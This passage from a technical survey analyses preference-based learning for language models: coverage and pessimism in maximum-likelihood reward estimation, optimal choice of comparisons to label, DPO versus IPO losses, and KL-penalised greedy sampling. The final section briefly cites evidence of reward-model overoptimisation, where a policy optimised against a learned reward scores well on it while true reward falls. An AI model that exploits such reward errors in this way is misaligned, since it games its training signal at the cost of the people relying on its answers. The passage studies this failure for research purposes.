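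A separate experiment, which used DPO for training, tested the choice of partner more directly. After three iterations, drawing both answers from the current model gave a win rate of 91.2% against the initial model and an average reward of −0.02. Drawing one of the answers from the initial model gave 89.4% and −2.63. (The printed table swaps the two rewards, which contradicts both the text and the main results.) As the theory predicts, a small difference in win rate against a weak opponent can accompany a large difference in reward.

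### Lower bounds

The main terms can be improved only slightly. For logistic bandits, Abeille and colleagues prove that regret must be at least of order $d\sqrt{\sigma'_*T}$, so the dependence on the slope at the best option, $\sigma'_*$, is unavoidable. For duels with linear rewards, Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ from a 2024 paper on Thompson sampling, and GINOP matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. They add that the method of Abeille and colleagues also confirms GINOP's dependence on $\sigma'_*$.

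These lower bounds do not show that the added $\kappa$ term is necessary. Results for SE-POPO suggest that a learner can avoid needing exponentially many comparisons by choosing what to compare against, at least when preference probabilities are linear in the features.

If the analyst can't choose which answers to compare, this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose a new answer is always compared with the same weak partner, and its lead is equally likely to be 9 or 10. In either case, the partner will usually win none of 1,000 comparisons, so even the best possible rule identifies the correct lead only 54% of the time.

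## From reward error to guarantees for learning from human feedback

Developers who train a language model on human comparisons care more about the model's answers than about the reward parameters. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that chooses an answer for each prompt, and its value $J(\pi)$ is the average true reward of those answers. When rewards are linear, $J(\pi) = \bar\phi(\pi)^\top\theta^*$, so the value depends on the policy only through its average feature vector $\bar\phi(\pi)$.

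Suppose the estimation error satisfies $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \le E$ and the data cover every direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\big|(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-\bar\phi(\pi')\big)\big| \;\le\; E\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi)-\bar\phi(\pi')\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

The second factor, the coverage term, is large when the two policies differ in a direction that the comparisons rarely measured. For the two end items in the earlier ten-item example, it is 9 if judges compare only neighbours and 3 if they compare all pairs equally often.

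Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimated value and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Since $\hat\pi$ looks at least as good as $\pi^*$, its true loss cannot exceed the error in the estimated difference:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; E\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)-\bar\phi(\hat\pi)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

The coverage term contains $\hat\pi$, which is a problem because maximising an estimated reward favours answers whose rewards are overestimated. The largest overestimates tend to occur where there is little data.

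### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues remove $\hat\pi$ from the bound by subtracting the uncertainty before maximising. Their pessimistic MLE chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta^\top\big(\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big) - E\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi)-v\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

a lower confidence limit on the policy's value relative to a reference vector $v$. Whenever the error bound holds, the chosen policy's true relative value is at least its lower limit. That limit is at least the one for $\pi^*$, which in turn is at most $2E\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ below the true relative value of $\pi^*$. Therefore

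$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2E\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} .$$

With the bound for the MLE, $E$ is of order $\frac1\gamma\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. The data now have to cover only the difference between the target policy and the reference. The same argument works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee of the same kind for comparisons of whole sequences of actions, and extends it to comparisons of single actions.

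The reference vector $v$ is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). With $v = 0$, the coverage term of the first answer is infinite, although the data measure the difference between the two answers, which is all that matters. With $v$ equal to the second answer's features, the coverage term is 1.

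Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the coverage term is at most $\Lambda$, no method can guarantee a loss below order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. Their hard problem has $d/3$ prompts, each with its own weights and two nearly tied answers, one of which judges rarely see. The pessimistic MLE matches this rate apart from the factor $1/\gamma$, which they treat as a constant. The proof needs $n$ to be at least of order $d^2\Lambda^2$ to satisfy the norm limit, but the theorem assumes only order $d\Lambda^2$.

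### Four answers and one decisive comparison

The earlier four-option problem, in which the MLE's policy keeps losing, has a single prompt and these answers.

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Judges compare A with B $n-1$ times and B with C once. B wins the single comparison with C 27% of the time. When it does, the estimated first weight is positive (except in rare samples where A wins almost every comparison with B), so A or B ranks first whatever the second weight is. Either choice loses at least 1, so the expected loss is about 0.27 in large samples, well above the 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues state. Their proof uses a concentration step that they state only for $n > 500$, which isn't needed here.

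Pessimism works here if C is the reference. D differs from C exactly as A differs from B, so the coverage term for D is close to 1. For A and B the term is about $\sqrt n$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in $E$, so their penalty never shrinks and the learner chooses C or D. With an ordinary 95% interval, the learner needs about 1,500 comparisons before it typically prefers D to C.

Least squares also fails on this design. Suppose judges give graded answers whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The single measurement of B against C then has the wrong sign 16% of the time, so the expected loss is at least 0.16 however often judges compare A with B. This lower bound rises to 0.31 if the standard deviation is 2, which makes a graded answer about as informative as a close binary one. The failure comes from poor coverage, and more comparisons of B with C would fix it for either estimator. With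 30 such comparisons, the probability that B wins at least half of them is below 1%.

Pessimism does not make up for poor coverage either. If the first weight were $+1$ instead of $-1$, A and B would be the good answers, but the pessimistic learner would still choose C or D and lose at least 1 every time. The plain MLE would again lose about 0.27. No rule can have an average loss below 0.27 over these two problems, because the single comparison is the only evidence that distinguishes them.

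The choice of reference therefore matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, but here that is B, which appears in every comparison. A valid 95% confidence set can't rule out a positive first weight after one comparison, so with B as the reference the pessimistic learner would stay with A or B and lose at least 1. This loss is consistent with their theorem, since the coverage term between D and B is about $\sqrt n$. The data form two groups of answers joined by one comparison, and pessimism keeps the learner in the group that contains the reference.

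### Clear winners

The bounds above are proportional to the reward error, but a small error changes the policy only when two answers have nearly equal rewards. If the best answer to every prompt has a reward at least $\Delta$ higher than any other answer, the loss is zero when every estimated reward difference is within $\Delta$ of its true value.

Even without a fixed margin, the loss often shrinks faster than the error. Suppose each prompt has two answers whose reward difference is uniformly distributed between $-G$ and $G$, and the estimated difference has a normal error with standard deviation $\tau$, much smaller than $G$. Wrong choices occur mostly when the true difference is about $\tau$ or less in size, which has probability of order $\tau/G$, and each one loses about $\tau$ in reward. The average loss is close to $\tau^2/(4G)$, which is 0.005 for $\tau = 0.2$ and $G = 2$. Quadrupling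 the data halves $\tau$ but reduces the loss to a quarter.

### Choosing which questions to label

If the developers can choose what to label, they can make the coverage term small in advance. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) does this with one method for both ratings and rankings. There are $L$ questions with $K$ answers each, and a budget of $n$ rounds. In each round, a judge rates or ranks all the answers to one question. The aim is to order the answers to every question correctly, including questions that no judge sees.

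Let $A_i$ be a matrix for question $i$. For ratings, its columns are the features of the answers, and for rankings they are the feature differences of all pairs of answers. The method, called Dope, draws questions from the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\log\det V_p, \qquad V_p = \sum_{i=1}^L p_i\,A_iA_i^\top .$$

This is a convex problem, and it took about 50 seconds to solve for 800 questions.

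Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the same distribution minimises the worst coverage over all questions, $\max_i\operatorname{tr}(A_i^\top V_p^{-1}A_i)$, and that the minimum is $d$. The derivative of $\log\det V_p$ with respect to $p_i$ is $\operatorname{tr}(A_i^\top V_p^{-1}A_i)$, and the average of these derivatives, weighted by $p$, is always $\operatorname{tr}(I) = d$. When the determinant is at its maximum, no derivative can exceed $d$, because otherwise moving probability to the question with the larger derivative would increase the determinant. Some optimal distribution uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ questions, regardless of how many are available.

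The gain over uniform sampling can be large. In the paper's example, $L-1$ of the $L$ questions have identical features, and only the last question gives information about the second of three weights. With 1,000 questions and 10,000 rounds of ratings, uniform sampling uses the last question about ten times, while the optimal design uses it in half of the rounds.

For ratings, they fit the parameter by ordinary least squares. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale 1, the squared errors in the predicted rewards, added up over the answers to any one question, are with probability at least $1-\delta$ at most

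$$\frac{d\,\big(16d+8\log(1/\delta)\big)}{n} .$$

The factor $d/n$ comes from the design, and the rest comes from the usual least-squares bound. The fixed-design theory applies because the choice of questions does not depend on the answers.

For rankings, they use the norm-limited MLE of Zhu and colleagues, and the bound becomes

$$C\,\frac{K^6\big(d^2+d\log(1/\delta)\big)}{n} .$$

Four of the six powers of $K$ come from the loose bound on the full-ranking MLE, and two come from summing the errors over all pairs. The constant $C$ depends on the minimum slope $\gamma$. Mukherjee and colleagues limit features and parameters to length at most 1 and obtain $\gamma = e^{-4}/4 \approx 0.0046$, so a squared error bound contains a factor $1/\gamma^2$ of about 48,000. They remark that their ranking bound has no extra factor $\kappa$, but this is only because the length limits fix the value of $\kappa$.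 If reward differences could reach 5 instead of 2, the same formula would give a factor of nearly 8 billion.

They also bound the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs. For a pair of answers whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the contribution is at most

$$\text{ratings:}\;\; 2\exp\Big(-\frac{\Delta^2n}{8d}\Big), \qquad \text{rankings:}\;\; \exp\Big(-\frac{\Delta^2n}{CK^4d}+d\Big).$$

For ratings, mistakes therefore become exponentially rare once the sample is large relative to $d/\Delta^2$. For rankings, the sample must be large relative to $d^2/\Delta^2$, because the proof bounds the error of the whole parameter vector instead of one reward difference, which puts an extra $d$ in the exponent. This proof also drops a factor of $K(K-1)/2$ that the proof of the error bound keeps, so for more than two answers it supports $K^6$ rather than the printed $K^4$.

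### What the design achieved in simulations

Mukherjee and colleagues ran four experiments and averaged each over 100 runs. They compared Dope with uniform sampling, an optimal design on the average features of each question, clustering, and APO, an earlier method that greedily reduces the largest error in a pair.

| Experiment | Questions | Answers each | Parameters | Rounds for closest baseline | Rounds for Dope to match it |
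|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ratings | 400 | 4 | 36 | Close, no figure stated | – |
| Synthetic rankings | 400 | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar dataset | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic dataset | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

These savings are much larger than the theory can explain. In the first experiment, at 100 rounds, the rating bound allows a typical error of 7.3 per answer, while no reward can exceed 6. The last two experiments used real questions and answers, but a fitted Plackett–Luce model generated the rankings from features reduced to a few dimensions by random projection. These two experiments therefore test the choice of questions when the model is correct.

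The design for rankings does not account for how certain each answer is. The Fisher information depends on the unknown $\theta^*$, so Mukherjee and colleagues replace it with its lower bound $\gamma\Sigma$, where the constant $\gamma$ does not affect which distribution is best. The alternative is to use some rounds to estimate $\theta^*$ and then compute a "plug-in" design from that estimate. They tested the plug-in design with two answers per question and 500 rounds.

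| Design | Largest prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dope | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| Plug-in after 400 rounds | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Plug-in after 300 rounds | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| Plug-in after 100 rounds | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| Design that uses the true $\theta^*$ | 9.2 | 0.092 |

Knowing the true slopes would reduce the prediction error by 42%, but using a rough estimate of them increased it. The plug-in design after 300 rounds had almost twice Dope's prediction error but ordered the answers about as well as Dope did, which again shows that reward errors often leave the choice unchanged.

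### Ratings against comparisons

The two halves of the design study can't show whether to ask for ratings or comparisons, because the study assumes how noisy the ratings are. We can compare ratings and comparisons by supposing that a judge perceives each reward with standard Gumbel noise, as in the derivation of the Bradley–Terry model. If the judge reports the perceived difference as a number, that number has variance $\pi^2/3 \approx 3.3$ whatever the true difference. If the judge reports only the winner, a single answer is as informative as a measurement of the difference with variance $1/\sigma'$.

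| True reward difference | Variance, number reported | Equivalent variance, winner reported | Binary answers needed per graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 22 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 150 | 46 |

For close pairs, then, reporting only the winner loses very little. Graded answers pay off when many pairs are lopsided.

The calculation assumes that judges use the scale in proportion to the reward. If they compress it by 10%, a true difference of 3 is estimated as 2.7 on average, and more data do not correct this. Graded answers to that question are still more accurate than binary ones up to about 200 answers, after which their bias outweighs the extra noise of binary answers. As with linear regression on raw labels, the compression changes the ranking only if it is uneven, for instance between topics or between judges who label different topics.

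Comparisons avoid part of this problem, because stretching or compressing the reporting scale does not change which option looks better. But judges are still not interchangeable. If one judge perceives rewards with twice as much noise as another, the noisier judge's log odds are half as large, which distorts a pooled estimate just as a compressed rating scale would.

### DPO and IPO

The choice between logistic and squared loss comes up again when developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse such methods together. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, let

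$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\mu(y')},$$

where $\mu$ is a base policy, usually the model before this training. Let $\omega = 1$ if the judge prefers $y$ and $\omega = -1$ otherwise. With a constant $\beta > 0$, the losses are

$$\text{DPO:}\;\; \log\big(1+e^{-\beta\omega h}\big), \qquad \text{IPO:}\;\; (\beta\omega h-1)^2 = (\beta h-\omega)^2 .$$

The second form of the IPO loss follows from $\omega^2 = 1$ and shows that IPO is a linear regression of the binary label on $\beta h$. If the true probability of preferring $y$ is $p$, the best value of $\beta h$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$ for DPO and $2p-1$ for IPO. As $p$ approaches 1, the best $h$ therefore grows without bound under DPO but never exceeds $1/\beta$ under IPO.

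The drawback is the unrealistic linear link. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and three answers have rewards 6, 3 and 0. IPO's best values of $\beta h$ are 0.905 for each neighbouring pair and 0.995 for the outer pair. No policy can match all three, because the two neighbouring values must add up to the outer one. DPO's values are 3, 3 and 6, which do add up.

IPO's squared loss acts on log-probability ratios, so the explicit formula for least squares applies only in a special case. If $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\phi(y)^\top\theta}$ with fixed features of whole answers, the normalising constant cancels in $h$, which is then linear in $\theta$, and the formula applies. A language model instead multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens, so the normalising constants of two different answers do not cancel, and the features change during training. IPO then needs a numerical search,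 as DPO does, and the exact error formula for least squares does not apply.

### Curvature and coverage in direct training

Agarwal and colleagues assume that some policy in the class minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, and they bound the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that benchmark policy and the trained one. If the trained policy's expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best and the curvature of the loss is at least $c$, its average squared error in $h$ on the training distribution is at most of order $\epsilon/c$. They then use a coverage constant to convert this into an error on the answers that the benchmark policy would give, and bound the divergence by the square root of that error, up to constants.

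The last step is loose when errors are small. If the log probabilities of two policies differ by a small error plus a constant, the divergence is about half the variance of the error, so it shrinks in proportion to the squared error.

The curvature $c$ is constant for squared loss and falls exponentially with the range of $h$ for logistic loss. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that squared loss gives the better bound, though they concede that it models preferences less realistically. They tested this by training a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise articles. Another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared the summaries with those the T5 model produced before preference training. The table gives values near the end of training.

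| Loss | Base policy | Average $h$ | Curvature in $\beta h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Initial model | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | Uniform | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared (IPO) | Initial model | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | Uniform | 4.9 | 2.0 |

Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, as the probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries fell towards zero. With squared loss, quality stayed near its peak. Using the initial model as the base policy gave a small, consistent improvement for squared loss.

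The experiment is better evidence for using squared loss in long training runs than for the theorem. At the reported $\beta = 0.1$, an average $h$ of 73 corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 99.93%, which is much more certain than people's judgments of summaries are likely to be. This is the separated-data problem described earlier, in which a flexible model can fit every label. Stopping at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse, and a penalty on $h$ might have too. The squared-loss values do not fit the theory perfectly either, since the exact minimiser of that loss would keep $h$ between $-2$ and $2$ at the reported $\beta = 0.5$. The study covers one task and one model, with an automatic judge.

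### Greedy sampling with a KL penalty

Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study the objective

$$J_\eta(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi[r] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}$. Their algorithm estimates the rewards by maximum likelihood, puts the estimates straight into this formula and samples from the result. It adds no bonus for uncertain answers and subtracts no penalty. In each online round it compares an answer from the current policy with one from $\pi_0$.

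This works because the penalty makes the loss quadratic in the reward error. Substituting the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ into the objective gives, for any policy $\hat\pi$,

$$J_\eta(\pi^*)-J_\eta(\hat\pi) = \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) \;\approx\; \frac\eta2\,\mathbb V_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r\big],$$

where the approximation holds for small errors when $\hat\pi$ comes from the estimates $\hat r$. If reward errors shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, the loss in round $t$ shrinks like $1/t$, and the total over $T$ rounds grows only like $\log T$. Without the penalty, the choice can jump from one answer to another after a tiny change in the estimates.

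Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\log T$ in the online setting. With a fixed dataset, reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, provided the data cover the target policy. These rates hold for the Bradley–Terry model and for general preferences without rewards, where earlier results gave regret of order $\sqrt T$ and required on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. In their simulations, greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with explicit optimism or pessimism.

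The penalty does not make up for missing data. With $\eta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy in the four-answer problem, the greedy policy still loses about 0.18 on average in large samples, because the first weight depends on one comparison. Online sampling avoids this problem because $\pi_0$ continues to generate all four answers.

The constants are also less favourable than the rates. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model no answer beats another more than 73% of the time. Their online bound for general preferences has a factor of $e^\eta$, which is also the largest factor by which an optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability under $\pi_0$. If training raises the probability of each token in a 100-token answer by 10%, the probability of the whole answer rises by a factor of about 14,000, so $e^\eta$ must be at least that large.

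### Assumptions that language models break

The assumption that features are fixed is the first to fail. When training changes the features, it also changes the data covariance, so good coverage under the old features does not guarantee good coverage under the new ones. Zhu and colleagues note that their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network. They suggest approximations, including penalties that keep the policy close to the original model, as InstructGPT's training did. Such a penalty makes the original model the reference, so the result depends on how well the comparisons connect that model's answers to better ones.

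The choice model is unlikely to be exactly right either, since real judges differ in how noisy their choices are and in what they value. The coverage term can't bound the resulting error on answers that nobody compared, because it accounts only for errors in $\hat\theta$, and the model may fit those answers much worse than it fits the data.

Developers can enforce the assumption of bounded rewards by clipping the rewards or limiting the parameters. Standard DPO does neither, and the summarisation runs show how far the implied rewards can grow. However, a tight limit introduces error if true reward differences exceed it.

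In practice, the resulting errors go in the direction the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward first rose and then fell as a policy was optimised against a learned reward model. They interpret this as the same failure as in their four-answer problem, where the learner prefers answers that look good only because there is little data about them.
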